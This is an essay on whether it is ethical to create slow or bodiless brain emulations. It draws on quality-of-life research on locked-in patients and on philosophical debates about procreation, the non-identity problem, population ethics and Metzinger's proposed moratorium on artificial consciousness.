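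People tended to be happier if they had been locked in for longer, were not anxious and had recovered some speech. Income, religion and living with a partner made no measurable difference. Only 21% spent most of the day on activities they considered important, but 82% were comfortable with their personal relationships.

Four of the 59 people who answered the question about euthanasia wanted it. Yet 58% of respondents did not want doctors to resuscitate them if their hearts stopped, including about half of those who rated themselves happy. Someone can enjoy her life and still refuse resuscitation, perhaps because she fears waking up with worse brain damage. But Bruno and colleagues accept that these answers make the happy ratings harder to interpret.

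A rating of zero is halfway between a person's own best and worst times, so it isn't the neutral level either. If someone's worst period was a dull year at school, she might rate her present life at −1 even though it is well worth living. For someone with a terrible past, a life rated zero might be quite bad.

Rousseau, Baumstarck and colleagues (2015), in *Quality of life in patients with locked-in syndrome*, followed members of the same association for six years, so their sample probably overlaps with Bruno's. They sent questionnaires to 197 people in 2007. Sixty-seven replied, and 39 of those replied again in 2013. Among the 30 people who rated their quality of life both times, it had improved for 11, stayed the same for 10 and worsened for 9.

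During those years, 11 of the 39 developed chronic pain or came to need a feeding tube, a breathing tube or a catheter. Their average rating in 2013 was 0.8, compared with 1.6 for the others, a gap that could easily be due to chance in such a small group. People who communicated with a yes-no code had a median rating of 2, compared with 3 for those who didn't use one. This difference was no longer statistically significant once Rousseau and colleagues accounted for suicidal thoughts.

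Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, or ALS, can leave people in a similar state by gradually destroying the nerve cells that control their muscles. For *An observational study on quality of life and preferences to sustain life* (2019), Kuzma-Kozakiewicz, Andersen and colleagues visited 19 locked-in patients with ALS at home in Poland. The patients answered by blinking or by looking at letters on a screen, and each interview took three or four hours. On the scale the French studies used, 11 rated their lives above zero and 8 below. Five had clinically significant depression, and two had a significant wish to die sooner.

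Doctors had put 12 of the patients on ventilators in an emergency, often without discussing it with them beforehand. But all 17 patients on invasive ventilation said they would choose it again. This is relevant to emulation because it suggests that people can come to value a life they did not choose, though it doesn't show that the doctors were right to decide for them.

### The disability paradox

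Many people with severe disabilities report a good quality of life when outsiders expect them to be miserable. Researchers call this the disability paradox, a term they credit to Albrecht and Devlieger. Sceptics' two main explanations are that the unhappiest people may not answer researchers' questions, and that those who do may have learned to expect very little.

The first explanation is a serious problem for the surveys. If everyone missing from Bruno and colleagues' analysis was unhappy, only 28% of the 168 people they invited were happy. If everyone missing was happy, the figure was 89%. Kuzma-Kozakiewicz and colleagues contacted the carers of 103 patients, and the same calculation gives a range from 11% to 92%. Neither extreme is likely, but the surveys don't show what proportion of all locked-in people are happy.

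The true proportion may be lower than the surveys suggest. The French patients whose answers were too incomplete to use had more pain than the rest. Many patients needed a carer's help to fill in the form, and may not have wanted to upset that carer. If unhappy patients die sooner, a survey of long-term survivors will also miss them, which could explain why people who had been locked in for longer were happier.

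Surveys also leave out those who can't communicate. *Quality of Life in Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis Patients*, a study of 66 people in Sardinia, reports quality of life for only 48 of them, because the other 18 were completely locked in or had dementia. Even patients who can communicate may not report their suffering. In *French Survey on Pain Perception and Management in Patients with Locked-In Syndrome*, 25 of 51 patients said they had pain, and most of those 25 had not told clinical staff.

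The second explanation is that the patients have adapted preferences, meaning they want less because they have stopped expecting more. A prisoner who no longer minds being in prison has not been treated well. Rousseau and colleagues discuss a similar idea from medicine called response shift, in which patients might change what they mean by quality of life, how much they care about different parts of it, or what they count as a high score.

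Only some of these changes would make the reports misleading. If a man now calls a day "good" when it feels as bad as the days he used to call terrible, his rating has gone up but his welfare hasn't. But if he used to live for football and now cares mostly about his children, his days may really be better than they would be if he still longed to play. A hedonist should count that as a gain. Desire theorists will disagree with each other about it, as they do about an emulation whose desires become more modest.

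Bruno and colleagues chose their scale partly to stop people from lowering their standards. Respondents had to compare their present lives with the best time they remembered from before the stroke, rather than with other patients' lives. This doesn't remove the problem, because memories change too. People with paraplegia may remember their past as happier than it was, which would make their present ratings too low rather than too high.

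The patients also don't seem to have simply resigned themselves to calling any life good. More than a quarter of Bruno's respondents said they were unhappy, and some were close to the bottom of the scale.

Defenders of the reports say that outsiders, not patients, are mistaken. Yoshiki, Morimoto and Urayama (2023), in *Understanding the Psychological Well-being of Patients With Locked-in Syndrome*, note that earlier studies found patients' quality of life to be better than carers and relatives assumed. In the Polish study, carers who lived with the patients thought they were significantly more depressed than the patients said they were. The carers also gave lower estimates of quality of life, but that difference could have been due to chance. A healthy person who imagines being locked in probably thinks about the terrible first weeks rather than an ordinary day eight years later.

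I would trust the patients over the outsiders about what their own lives are like, while trusting the percentages much less.

People who have lived with a condition for years can judge it better than people who only imagine it, so the surveys are good evidence that a person can lose almost all movement and still have a life worth continuing.

### People who cannot move at all

Some people with ALS eventually lose control of their eyes as well, and doctors call them completely locked-in. Séguin, Maby and colleagues (2024), in *The challenge of controlling an auditory BCI*, point out that this can make it impossible even to tell whether the patient is conscious. To an observer, such a patient is much like a bodiless emulation that cannot send messages.

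In *Spelling interface using intracortical signals in a completely locked-in patient*, Chaudhary, Vlachos and colleagues (2022) describe how they communicated with a completely locked-in German man in his thirties. He had last communicated, through tiny eye movements, in February 2019. The next month, surgeons put two small grids of electrodes into the parts of his brain that control movement. The researchers first asked him to imagine moving his hand, tongue or feet, but found no usable signal in almost three months.

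They then tried letting him hear his own brain activity as a computer tone, which rose when certain neurons fired faster and fell when they fired more slowly. He learned to raise the tone for yes and lower it for no. A synthesized voice read out groups of letters and then single letters, and he chose the ones he wanted.

He tried to spell on 107 days and produced intelligible messages on 44 of them, averaging about one character a minute. He thanked the researchers and told them how to improve the software. He asked for a head massage and for people to raise his head when visitors came. He also asked to hear an album by the band Tool and to have a beer, which had to go through his feeding tube. He invited his four-year-old son to watch Disney's *Robin Hood* with him.

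He evidently still had things to look forward to, although a request for beer is not a rating of well-being. Most of these things involved his body or other people. He could hear, and he cared about how his head and hands were positioned. An emulated mind without a body could want these things only by remembering them.

An emulation running at k = 1/1000 would talk slightly more slowly than he spelled. A person who talks at 150 words a minute produces roughly 900 characters a minute, which becomes 0.9 characters per clock minute at that speed. His family and the researchers were willing to wait for his words, so a slow emulation's family might wait for hers. The wait would be much easier for her than it was for him, because she would seem to herself to be talking normally.

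Before this study, some researchers suspected that completely locked-in patients might lose the ability to form intentions. *Your Thoughts are (were) Free!* connects this idea with the psychologist Edward Taub's experiments on monkeys in the 1960s. Taub cut the nerves that carried sensation from a monkey's arm, but not the nerves that moved it. The monkey stopped using the arm, although it could still have moved it. *Brain Function, Learning, and Role of Feedback in Complete Paralysis* (2024) suggests that complete paralysis may weaken the production of ideas in a similar way, because a patient's thoughts no longer have rewarding effects.

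If this is right, a bodiless mind might gradually stop wanting or planning anything. The German patient is evidence against the strongest version of the idea, but he had been out of contact for only four or five months when he began to spell. *Long-term use of a neural prosthesis in progressive paralysis* describes another patient, who became completely locked-in during a 27-month study and could still answer yes-no questions through brain responses to flickering lights. Neither case shows what happens after years without any response from the world. Some thinking may also be rewarding in itself, as when someone sees how to finish a proof.

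### Patients who moved too slowly to notice

The neurologist Oliver Sacks described survivors of the 1917–1928 epidemic of encephalitis lethargica, or sleepy sickness, who seemed to live at a different speed from everyone around them. The disease had left many of them with extreme parkinsonism. Sacks (2004), in *Speed*, recalls a patient, Miron V., who used to sit in a hospital corridor with one arm raised, apparently motionless. When Sacks asked about these frozen poses, Miron replied indignantly that he had only been wiping his nose. Sacks took about twenty photographs over several hours and made them into a flick-book, which showed Miron wiping his nose about a thousand times more slowly than normal.

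The figure happens to match k = 1/1000, but Miron was not slowed as a whole, since his reply to Sacks would have taken over an hour at that speed. Sacks' account of another patient, Hester Y., also suggests that perception and movement can slow by different amounts. Sacks showed her a line drawing of a cube that most people see flip between two orientations every few seconds. When she was slowed, she saw it flip every minute or two, which is tens of times slower than normal rather than a thousand.

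These patients are therefore more like an emulation whose brain processes are no longer synchronised than one that is uniformly slow. But they show that someone can be extremely slow without feeling slow. Sacks also quotes the neurologist William Gooddy, who reported that people with ordinary Parkinson's disease may think they are moving normally until they look at a clock, which seems to be going very fast. But some people do feel their slowness, such as a friend of Sacks with parkinsonism who compared it to being stuck in a vat of peanut butter.

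All of these are case reports, and Sacks' need particular care. Nautilus' *The Confabulations of Oliver Sacks* and Horgan's (2025) *Oliver Sacks Fudged Facts. Does That Bother Me?* both discuss evidence, which Rachel Aviv found in Sacks' unpublished journals and reported in the New Yorker, that he had invented parts of his patients' stories. Unless someone can produce the flick-book, it would be unwise to rely much on the story about Miron's nose. The argument that a uniformly slowed emulation would notice nothing is based on relative timing and doesn't depend on Miron's case.

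### From patients to emulations

The woman with a simulated body and companions has lost less than any of these patients, since she can walk, talk and hold someone's hand. If many people can live well while almost completely paralysed, it would be odd to assume she could not. She might also avoid some of their hardships, such as chronic pain, infections and depending on a ventilator.

The evidence is much less reassuring about the bodiless woman. Locked-in patients can usually hear and feel, and those in the surveys had people who looked after them and understood their answers. She would have none of this. We also can't estimate her welfare by adding up the effects of flotation, solitary confinement and paralysis, because people in each of those conditions still had something that may have helped them bear the rest, such as a prisoner's exercise in his cell or a paralysed man's chance to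 listen to his son. She would be much closer to the locked-in patients if she had a working link to other people, but no survey has covered the situation she would be in without one.

She would probably also need time to adapt. Bruno and colleagues say that a locked-in patient's well-being may take as long as a year to settle, and they suggest that doctors wait until then before accepting a request to die. If an emulation needs the same amount of subjective time, she would need a thousand clock years, and her machine would probably not last that long. She might live through only the period of adjustment, when people are usually most unhappy. Slowness could therefore make a bodiless life worse, even though she would never notice how slowly she was running.

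The comparison is weaker still for a mind that has never had a body. The locked-in patients knew what they had lost, and missing it presumably caused some of their unhappiness. A mind that had never walked or heard a voice might miss neither. But the happy patients had learned to enjoy things and to love people while they had working bodies, and they could still draw on that. A mind without such a past might have no frustrated wishes because it had never become able to want or enjoy anything.

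## When a limited life may be created

A team that can't tell whether an emulation will enjoy anything still has to decide whether to start her. Philosophers have long argued about a similar decision, whether to have a child whose life will be hard, and most of their answers rely on one of three standards.

### Three standards for creating someone

The neutral standard, the most permissive, allows people to create anyone whose life will be above the neutral level. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem*, David Boonin defends it by arguing that an act is wrong only if it is bad for someone, and that creating someone whose life is worth having is not bad for her. Joel Feinberg, as cited in the encyclopedia's *Parenthood and Procreation* (2012), compares birth to a rescue. If a rescuer breaks a man's leg while saving his life, the broken leg is a necessary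 part of a greater good. Feinberg thinks the same is true of the hardships in a life that is good overall.

The decent-minimum standard is stricter. Bonnie Steinbock argues in *Wrongful Life and Procreative Decisions* that it is wrong to create someone who probably won't have a minimally decent life, even if her life would be better than nothing. Steinbock thinks a decent life holds a reasonable promise of the things that make human life good, such as pleasure, learning and relationships. Michael Freeman, who also defends the standard, says that responsible parents want their children to have good and fulfilling lives, so people who can't offer certain minimum conditions should not have children. Laura Purdy lists clean water, nutritious food, shelter, education and medical care as minimum conditions. Her list seems to imply that many of the world's children, perhaps most, should not have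 been born, which is a good reason to keep the minimum low.

The rights standard forbids creating someone if one of her rights is bound to be violated. James Woodward supports it with the example of an airline agent who refuses to sell Smith a ticket because of Smith's race. The plane then crashes, killing everyone on board. The agent accidentally saved Smith's life but still wronged him, so an act can wrong someone without leaving him worse off. David Velleman thinks that a child has a right to be born into good enough circumstances, and that she doesn't give up this right by later being glad she was born.

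A life can fail the rights standard and still meet the decent minimum, or the reverse. A cheerful slave might have pleasure, learning and friends even though her creator violated her rights, and the creator of a dull life that falls below the decent minimum might not have violated any particular right.

### The non-identity problem

Much of the neutral standard's appeal comes from the non-identity problem, a puzzle that Derek Parfit made famous. He imagined a fourteen-year-old girl who decides to have a child now, although she could give a child a much better start if she waited several years. It seems she should wait. But a child conceived years later would come from a different egg and be a different person. The child she has now could not have had the better start, so if his life is worth living, it is hard to see how she has made anything worse for him.

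A team could defend a slow emulation in the same way. Suppose it can run a particular woman only at k = 1/1000 or not at all. If she complains that she is missing her daughter's life, the team can reply that she would otherwise have had no life.

This defence works less often for emulations than for children, because a scan can be stored on a disk, while an egg lasts only a short time. If the team expects to have a faster computer in ten years, it can start the same scan then, and presumably the same person will wake up. It could also start her slowly now and move her to the faster machine later. She would experience less than four days in those ten years. If the team leaves her on the slow machine, she can complain that she, and not just some other possible person, could have had a better life.

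The same point applies to a bodiless emulation. Simulating a body would at most double the computing power needed, so a team that can run an emulation without a body can usually add one, if necessary by running at half the speed. The choice will rarely be between a bodiless life and no life, except where nobody yet knows how to connect a simulated body to a human brain.

The non-identity problem arises when a team chooses which person to emulate. The team might have a damaged scan of one man and a clean scan of another, and run the damaged one because that man's family is paying. He can't say that he would have been better off if the team had chosen the other scan, because then he would not have been emulated.

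Some philosophers conclude that we should compare outcomes without asking who is in them. On the total theory, which adds up everyone's welfare, the team should prefer the clean scan because that man's life will contain more welfare.

### Wronging someone without making her worse off

Other philosophers try to explain how the person herself could have a complaint. Seana Shiffrin imagines someone who drops gold bars from the sky as gifts, one of which hits you on the head. You may be glad to have the gold, but the giver has still harmed you and should not have done so without your consent. Shiffrin thinks Feinberg's rescuer is different because he harms the man to save him from something worse. Creating a person gives her what Shiffrin calls a pure benefit, but it also imposes suffering on her without saving her from anything worse.

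On Shiffrin's view, a slow emulation's loneliness is a harm that her creators imposed, and her pleasures don't automatically excuse what they did. But if the emulation is the same person as the woman who died, starting her is much more like a rescue, and Shiffrin's objection is far weaker.

Shiffrin's argument could rule out having children altogether, since every life involves some harm and nobody consents to being born. Shiffrin concludes only that having children is more morally troubling than people usually think. This conclusion is reasonable, but a team can't use it to decide how much harm is too much.

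Woodward and Velleman's appeal to rights works best in cases like one from Gregory Kavka. A couple signs a contract to conceive a child and sell it at birth to a rich man as a slave for $50,000. The child's life is worth living, and without the contract the couple would have had a different child or none. Almost everyone still thinks the couple has done something terrible, and the child's right not to be a slave explains why.

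Parfit doubted that a right could matter much if its holder is glad it was violated. Surgeons may cut open an unconscious patient who needs heart surgery because they can assume he would agree. Perhaps a creator can also assume the agreement of someone who will be glad to exist.

The rights standard also seems too strict in some cases. If an enslaved couple can't escape, any child they have will be a slave too, but few people would say that they do wrong by having one. Hallie Liberto's account of exploitation can distinguish the two couples, because only the couple with the contract profits from treating the child unfairly.

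This distinction is useful for emulations. A family that can only afford to run a dying mother slowly has not exploited her, but a company that starts her at the same speed because visitors will pay to watch her might have, even if her days are the same. Liberto's account doesn't help much when a team creates a limited life through carelessness and gains nothing from it.

### Benatar's asymmetry

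David Benatar would reject all these compromises. He argues that pain is bad and pleasure is good, but that the absence of pain is good even if nobody exists to enjoy it, while the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody is deprived of it. If we never create the emulated woman, the absence of her pains is good and the absence of her pleasures is not bad. If we do create her, her pains are bad. Not existing therefore has an advantage over existing and no disadvantage, so creating her harms her, even if her only pain is a single pinprick in an otherwise delightful life.

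The main objection is that Benatar applies different standards to the pain and the pleasure of a person who never exists. If nobody is there to miss the pleasure, then nobody is there to benefit from the absence of pain either. And if the absence of pain is good because she would have suffered had she existed, then the absence of pleasure is bad because she would have enjoyed it.

Benatar replies that his asymmetry explains other things most of us believe, such as that we have a duty not to create miserable people but no duty to create happy ones. This is some evidence for the asymmetry, but a simpler explanation is that a miserable person we create can complain, while nobody exists to complain if we don't create a happy one. We can accept that explanation without thinking that a wonderful life is a harm because it includes a pinprick.

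His argument counts against starting any life that contains pain, so it gives no special reason to worry about slow or bodiless emulations. A philosophical Vulcan, who feels nothing good or bad, is one of the few people whose creation he would have no reason to regret for their own sake.

### Many cheap lives

The total theory avoids the non-identity problem but leads to what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. It implies that for any large population of people with excellent lives, some much larger population of people with lives barely worth living would be better, because their small amounts of welfare would add up to a greater total.

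For humans, choosing between a few long lives and many short ones is mostly a thought experiment. Emulation could make it a practical decision about how to use computing time, since copying software costs much less than scanning another brain. Suppose a computer can run 1,000 emulations at human speed for 80 years, and each day of their lives is worth one unit of welfare. Each emulation gets about 29,200 units, for a total of 29.2 million. The same computer could instead run a million copies for about 29 days each, a thousand at a time. If each copy's days are worth 1.1 units, it gets only about 32 units, but the total rises to 32.1 million, so the total theory favours the million short lives.

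Running the million slowly, all at once, would achieve this result less efficiently. At the prices used earlier, the money needed to run 1,000 emulations at human speed for an hour would run only about half a million at k = 1/1000, and together they would live through half as many subjective hours. Under the total theory, the slow emulations would be the better choice if welfare depended on clock time, but probably not if it depends on subjective time.

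Kent (2017), in *Replication Ethics*, asks whether copies should count separately. He imagines running the same life N times on sealed computers, with the same surroundings and random numbers, so that nothing differs between runs. This might be N times as valuable as running it once, or only as valuable as one life, lived in a physically unusual way. If repetition adds nothing, the easiest way to reach the Repugnant Conclusion, copying one life many times, fails. But this holds only while the copies stay identical, and a million copies who met different people or read different books would soon be living different lives.

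Critical-level utilitarianism is meant to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion by setting a critical level of welfare, L, above neutral. Creating n people who each have lifetime welfare w adds n(w − L) to the value of the world. If L = 10, a hundred lives at +2 add 100 × (2 − 10) = −800, so on this view creating them makes the world worse even though each life is worth living.

Ten lives of terrible suffering, at −50 each, add 10 × (−50 − 10) = −600, so the theory ranks creating them above creating a hundred people who are mildly glad to be alive. Gustaf Arrhenius named this the Sadistic Conclusion.

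Steinbock's decent minimum doesn't have this problem, because it is a test of whether a creator wrongs the person created, not a method for adding lives together. It would forbid creating either group.

### Hanson's poor but comfortable workers

Hanson expects competition to create a great many emulations who work long hours for wages that barely cover their running costs, but he thinks their lives would be worth living. In a comment on *Superintelligence 18*, a post for an online reading group on Nick Bostrom's book, he points out that most people in history were poor and that being poor is not like being a slave. Poor emulations need not feel pain, hunger, cold or sickness, and their simulated homes could look luxurious to us.

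The post also quotes Hanson's reply to people who find this future repellent. Foragers criticized the way farmers lived, and farmers criticized industrial life. He says that before we reject our descendants, we should study in detail what they would enjoy and take pride in.

Hanson is right that emulations could escape much of what made poverty miserable, but someone without pain or hunger might still be bored or lonely. One commenter replied that removing the miseries of poverty can improve a life only so far, and that pleasant surroundings give only limited pleasure. Another argued that workers who thought only about their jobs would outcompete those who enjoyed their surroundings. Hanson answered that a room can be luxurious without being distracting.

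The post summarizes Bostrom's other worries. Employers would often find it convenient to copy a worker for one task and then switch the copy off, which is in a sense killing a person. People who worked all the time might not be happy, although employers might choose people who love work. Employers might also favour minds that like being treated as slaves.

If Hanson is right about how these lives would feel, he has shown only that they meet the neutral standard. They might also reach a decent minimum, since his workers would have colleagues and could learn. But a worker whose employer deletes her after every task has a complaint about her rights, even if she was comfortable while she worked.

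### Ending a life you created

*A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* (Schwitzgebel and Garza, 2015) describes a creator who thinks he may end the life he creates whenever he likes. He builds a robot with human-level intelligence and emotions for $1,000 and maintains it for $10 a month. After a couple of years, he decides to spend the $10 on a magazine subscription instead. When the robot objects, he tells it to be grateful for the time it has had, since he would never have built it if he had expected to pay forever.

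People sometimes defend humane farming by arguing that a steer with a happy life exists only because the rancher plans to kill it for meat, so the arrangement as a whole seems good for the steer. Schwitzgebel and Garza are unsure whether this argument works for steers, but they reject it for robots like this one. They compare the robot's creator to two imagined parents, Ana and Vijay, who have a son and raise him happily for eight years. On his ninth birthday, they decide they would rather buy a boat than keep supporting him. Nobody else can easily take him, so they kill him painlessly. They would not have had him if they had expected to support him until he was eighteen.

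Ana and Vijay's excuse is obviously terrible, because it treats two decisions as one. If they had decided not to have a child, he would never have existed and could not have complained. But now that he is alive, he would go on living if they didn't kill him, so killing him takes a great deal from him, whatever they had in mind nine years earlier.

Schwitzgebel and Garza conclude that creators owe more to the minds they create than to strangers. Someone who creates such a mind becomes responsible for supporting it, or at least for giving it a fair chance of a satisfactory life. If she can also choose its features, perhaps even its usual level of happiness, she is responsible for those too. They compare the creator to a parent, or to a god when the mind lives in a simulation that one person controls. Witkowski and Schwitzgebel (2024), in *The Ethics of Life as It Could Be*, also deny that artificial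 life matters less because it owes its existence to us.

Slowness makes this duty hard to carry out. Eighteen subjective years at k = 1/1000 take 18,000 clock years, and nobody can promise to pay for electricity for that long. But a creator can make reasonable provision. At the earlier prices, a slow emulation costs about $175 a year, so a fund of $17,500 earning 1% would pay for her indefinitely if prices and interest rates held. If a team starts her with one year's money and no plan, it provides for less than nine subjective hours, and any life beyond that depends on someone else paying.

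Whether an emulation may be created also depends on who will control the machine. Chomanski imagines a genie who offers to turn a frozen embryo into a child with good prospects, but a man called Balthasar will control a device in her body that can change her moods and personality or kill her. Chomanski thinks accepting is permissible if Balthasar and everyone else can be relied on to act justly, but not in a world of cruel people. In the real world, the answer depends on whether institutions give people like Balthasar good reasons to protect the child. So to justify starting an emulation, a team has to describe what the emulation's life will be like, who will be able to change it, and what would stop that person from abusing the power.

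### Who can judge in advance

A team could ask the person it plans to scan for her consent. Her consent matters most if the emulation will be the same person, because she is then choosing her own future, much as a patient does when agreeing to surgery. Unlike most patients, though, she can't learn from others who have had the procedure, because nobody can tell her what it's like to live without a body.

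If the emulation will be a new person, the woman is consenting for someone else. She may know the emulation's tastes better than any parent knows a future child's, but she won't be the one living its life. One commenter on *Superintelligence 18* suggested that some people will always agree to be copied with almost no assurances, because they don't identify with their copies and care only about themselves. A team that accepts the first volunteers may therefore select the people whose consent should count least.

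The other obvious judge is the emulation herself, once she has tried her new life. Her verdict would be better informed, but it would come after the decision to create her, and perhaps long after. At k = 1/1000, she would take 19 years to live through one subjective week, and a bodiless emulation without a link to the outside could not communicate her verdict at all.

Selection can make these verdicts misleading. Suppose a team starts emulations of 100 people without bodies, and after a month only five say they are glad to exist. The team deletes the other 95 and makes 20 copies of each of the five. All 100 emulations now say they are glad to exist, and they may well be telling the truth. But the approval rate has risen from 5% to 100% without bodiless life becoming any better for a typical person, and the new survey leaves out the 95 who were deleted.

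Selection is more misleading when willing people are rare. Hanson points out that if a large share of people were willing to make copies that earn low wages, employers would hardly need to select for willingness. Their workers' contentment would then be less suspicious than if only one person in a million were willing.

Editing an emulation is harder to assess because it can change her feelings, her reports or her preferences. If an engineer makes her feel less lonely, a hedonist should count the edit as an improvement. Schwitzgebel and Garza's view might even require it, since a creator who can choose someone's usual level of happiness should not make her miserable for no reason. If the engineer changes only what she says about her loneliness, her reports are no longer evidence of how lonely she is. If he removes her wish for company, the problem of adapted preferences returns, but unlike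 a prisoner who adapts by himself, she has had her preferences changed by someone who controls her conditions.

Before relying on an edited emulation's approval, the team could ask an unedited version of her whether she would accept the change and why. The team should also preserve the edited emulation's ability to object, because someone who is content whatever happens can't warn them that her simulated body is failing or that her surroundings have frozen.

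### Emulations nobody can cure

Early emulations are likely to go wrong in ways their makers did not expect. In a passage from *Ethics of brain emulations* quoted in BioEdge's *Great suffering software!*, Sandberg (2014) reasons that if we may not pull the plug on a human in the same condition as a faulty emulation, we may not pull it on the emulation either. We might then have many emulation "patients" who use a lot of resources, teach researchers nothing new and have no realistic chance of a cure. In a talk reported by Gizmodo, he added that some emulations might have rights and yet have "existences not worth experiencing", or be unable to say what they want.

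Unlike a human patient, an emulation can be paused. A paused emulation presumably feels nothing, and storing her would cost about $88 a year at the prices given earlier. If her life is clearly miserable and she can't express a wish, pausing her seems better than running or deleting her, because it stops the suffering and leaves a cure possible. But if nobody ever restarts her, it is hard to say how her fate differs from death. Pausing also doesn't help when the team can't tell whether she is suffering or only strange.

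Restoring an earlier copy would work if the damage happened while she was running, though she would lose whatever she had experienced since that copy was made. If the scan itself was faulty, there is no healthy copy to restore.

These risks affect the decision to create anyone. Suppose a new scanning method has a 90% chance of producing a life worth +100 and a 10% chance of producing one worth −500 before anyone notices the fault. The expected value is 90 − 50 = +40, so someone who applies the neutral standard to averages would go ahead. But if the team scans ten people, it should expect about one of them to have a life much worse than nothing, and the other nine people's good lives don't compensate him. Before the first scan, someone who cares about each person's complaint will want a much lower failure rate and a plan for looking after the patients.

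### The standards applied to the four cases

The three standards lead to different advice for the team that emulates the healthy woman of fifty. The conclusions below assume that the scan is sound and the operator means well, and they treat the emulation as a new person.

| Case | Neutral standard | Decent minimum | Rights standard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slow with companions | Probably passes | Passes if the machine is likely to last | Passes if someone provides for her |
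| Slow and alone | Uncertain | Probably fails | Doubtful if she could have had companions |
| Bodiless at human speed | Unknown | Fails | Probably fails |
| Slow and bodiless | Unknown, with worse odds | Fails | Probably fails |

The woman with companions can enjoy herself, learn and have friends, but she may not last long. With a 1% yearly risk of destruction, she can expect about 36 subjective days. Few people would deliberately conceive a child who would live for five weeks, but she could do much more in that time than a newborn because she starts with an adult's abilities. She could finish a short book or fall in love. Reasonable people could disagree about whether that is a decent life. Backups and a proper fund would make the answer much clearer.

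The standards differ most in the case of the slow woman who lives alone. Her eleven days of writing to her daughter might be happy enough to put her life above neutral, especially if it ended soon afterwards. If it continued, within weeks of her time she would outlive everyone she knew, and she could then write only to strangers, each for a few weeks. Relationships are on Steinbock's list, and hers would keep ending soon after they began. A defender of the neutral standard could still permit her creation. A defender of the decent minimum would tell the team to emulate some of her friends as well, or to wait for a faster machine.

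Nobody knows whether either bodiless woman would be above neutral. Kent concedes that a human life in isolation might be miserable and not good in itself, so he gives his imaginary emulations rich surroundings and company. If the woman became a Vulcan, the neutral standard would give the team no reason to create her or not to. She would fail the decent minimum even if she were mildly content, because she would have no relationships and perhaps no pleasure. The slow bodiless woman's prospects are worse, because she might not live long enough to get used to her condition.

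Whether creating the two bodiless women would violate a right depends on which rights people have. If prisoners have a right not to be kept indefinitely without human contact, an innocent woman surely has it too, and creating either of these women would violate it from her first moment.

The verdicts change if the emulation is the same person who agreed to the scan. The team is then continuing a life, which needs less justification than creating one, and people can give up some of their rights. A hermit may choose to live alone, but he can change his mind and walk to the nearest village. A bodiless woman with no link to the outside could not tell the team that she wanted to stop. Her agreement would count for much more if the team promised to connect her hearing and speech after a subjective month and ask her again.

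## Arguments for and against banning creation

A promise to reconnect a bodiless woman after a month is only as reliable as the team that makes it. Some philosophers think no team should make such promises yet, because nobody knows enough about artificial minds to create them responsibly. They want governments to ban attempts to create them.

### Metzinger's moratorium

Metzinger (2021), in *Artificial Suffering*, calls for a worldwide ban until 2050 on all research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks producing it. The ban would cover any system that isn't biological, so it would prohibit emulating a person, regardless of the emulation's speed or body. Metzinger doesn't say how likely consciousness has to be for a project to count as too risky. The ban would presumably allow mapping a dead brain but might not allow running an emulated mouse.

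Metzinger also wants funding for research on what suffering is. Depending on the results, governments could lift the ban early, extend it or allow only some kinds of artificial experience.

Metzinger argues that we should never risk adding to the world's suffering without very good reasons, especially if the increase could be huge and irreversible. He also thinks preventing suffering is more important than increasing happiness. We can't calculate the risk, because we don't yet have a good theory of consciousness or an account of suffering that would apply to machines as well as animals. The number of victims could be enormous. About 108 billion people have lived so far, and Metzinger thinks conscious machines might one day far outnumber humans, while at most a few million people would be responsible for how those machines felt. He concludes that it is unethical to run a risk that could be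 this large when nobody can estimate it.

The worry about scale is particularly serious for emulations because every copy of a scan shares its faults. If a scan has a 10% chance of a hidden fault that makes life miserable, a team that runs a thousand copies of it takes a 10% chance of creating a thousand miserable people.

Slowness makes the possible harm less serious if subjective time is the right measure. In one calendar year, a million emulations running at 1/1000 of human speed live through as much as a thousand running at human speed. Slowness also adds little uncertainty about what an emulation feels, because a brain that slows down together with its surroundings passes through the same states as before. Lacking a body adds a great deal of uncertainty, because the patients and volunteers who come closest to a bodiless life all kept their bodies. A team creating a bodiless emulation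 would therefore be guessing what it feels.

In a more speculative part of the paper, Metzinger assumes that almost all humans experience more suffering than joy over a lifetime. He thinks evolution shaped our moods to spread our genes, not to make us happy, and that we deceive ourselves about the result. If he is right, even a perfect emulation of a cheerful woman would probably have a bad life, and supporters of a ban would hardly need the argument from ignorance. But most people don't describe their lives this way, and if we dismiss their reports as self-deception, it's hard to see what evidence could count against him. His case for the moratorium doesn't depend on this assumption.

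### What a mind needs in order to suffer

Metzinger proposes four necessary conditions for suffering. The system must be conscious. It must have a conscious model of itself, so that it experiences the suffering as its own. It must have states that feel bad, which it wants to end. And it must be unable to experience those states as mere representations. Someone in agony may tell herself that pain is only a signal in her brain, but it still feels like an undeniable fact about her. Metzinger claims that blocking any one of these conditions would prevent suffering, but not that meeting all four is enough to cause it.

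An accurate emulation of a person would presumably meet all four conditions, and one without a body may meet them too. Metzinger traces the sense of ownership to experiencing oneself as located in a body at a particular place and time, but he also discusses bodiless dreams and out-of-body experiences in which people still identify with something. The emulated woman would still have a model of herself that formed over fifty years in a body, so a team can't count on the missing body to protect her.

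Metzinger also distinguishes suffering that starts with the body, such as pain from an injury, from suffering that starts with frustrated long-term or social wishes. A bodiless mind would avoid most bodily suffering if the software sent her brain sensible signals. She could still suffer badly from frustrated wishes, for example if she realized that her creators regarded her as a research tool.

He suggests measuring suffering by counting its smallest units, which are single moments when a self feels bad. If these moments slow down with the brain, a subjective hour of toothache contains the same number of them at any speed, so counting them agrees with measuring pain in subjective time.

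Engineers might be able to build conscious machines that don't suffer. Metzinger describes a system that identifies only with awareness itself, so that its frustrated goals never feel like its own problem. Suffering helps to regulate behavior, though, and *On the ethics of constructing conscious AI* (2023) raises doubts about whether a machine could get such practical benefits without the experience. Even if such machines are possible, this approach would do little for emulations, because an emulation copies a human mind, including its fear of death. If an engineer removed the emulation's sense of self, it would no longer emulate the person who agreed to the scan.

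### Narrower and broader cases for a ban

Some people think that even a very small chance of AI causing extreme human suffering deserves serious attention, and others think the same about humans causing extreme suffering to an AI. Beckers (2018), in *AAAI*, considers the assumptions behind both worries problematic, but argues that anyone who takes them seriously has a duty to campaign for a ban on conscious AI.

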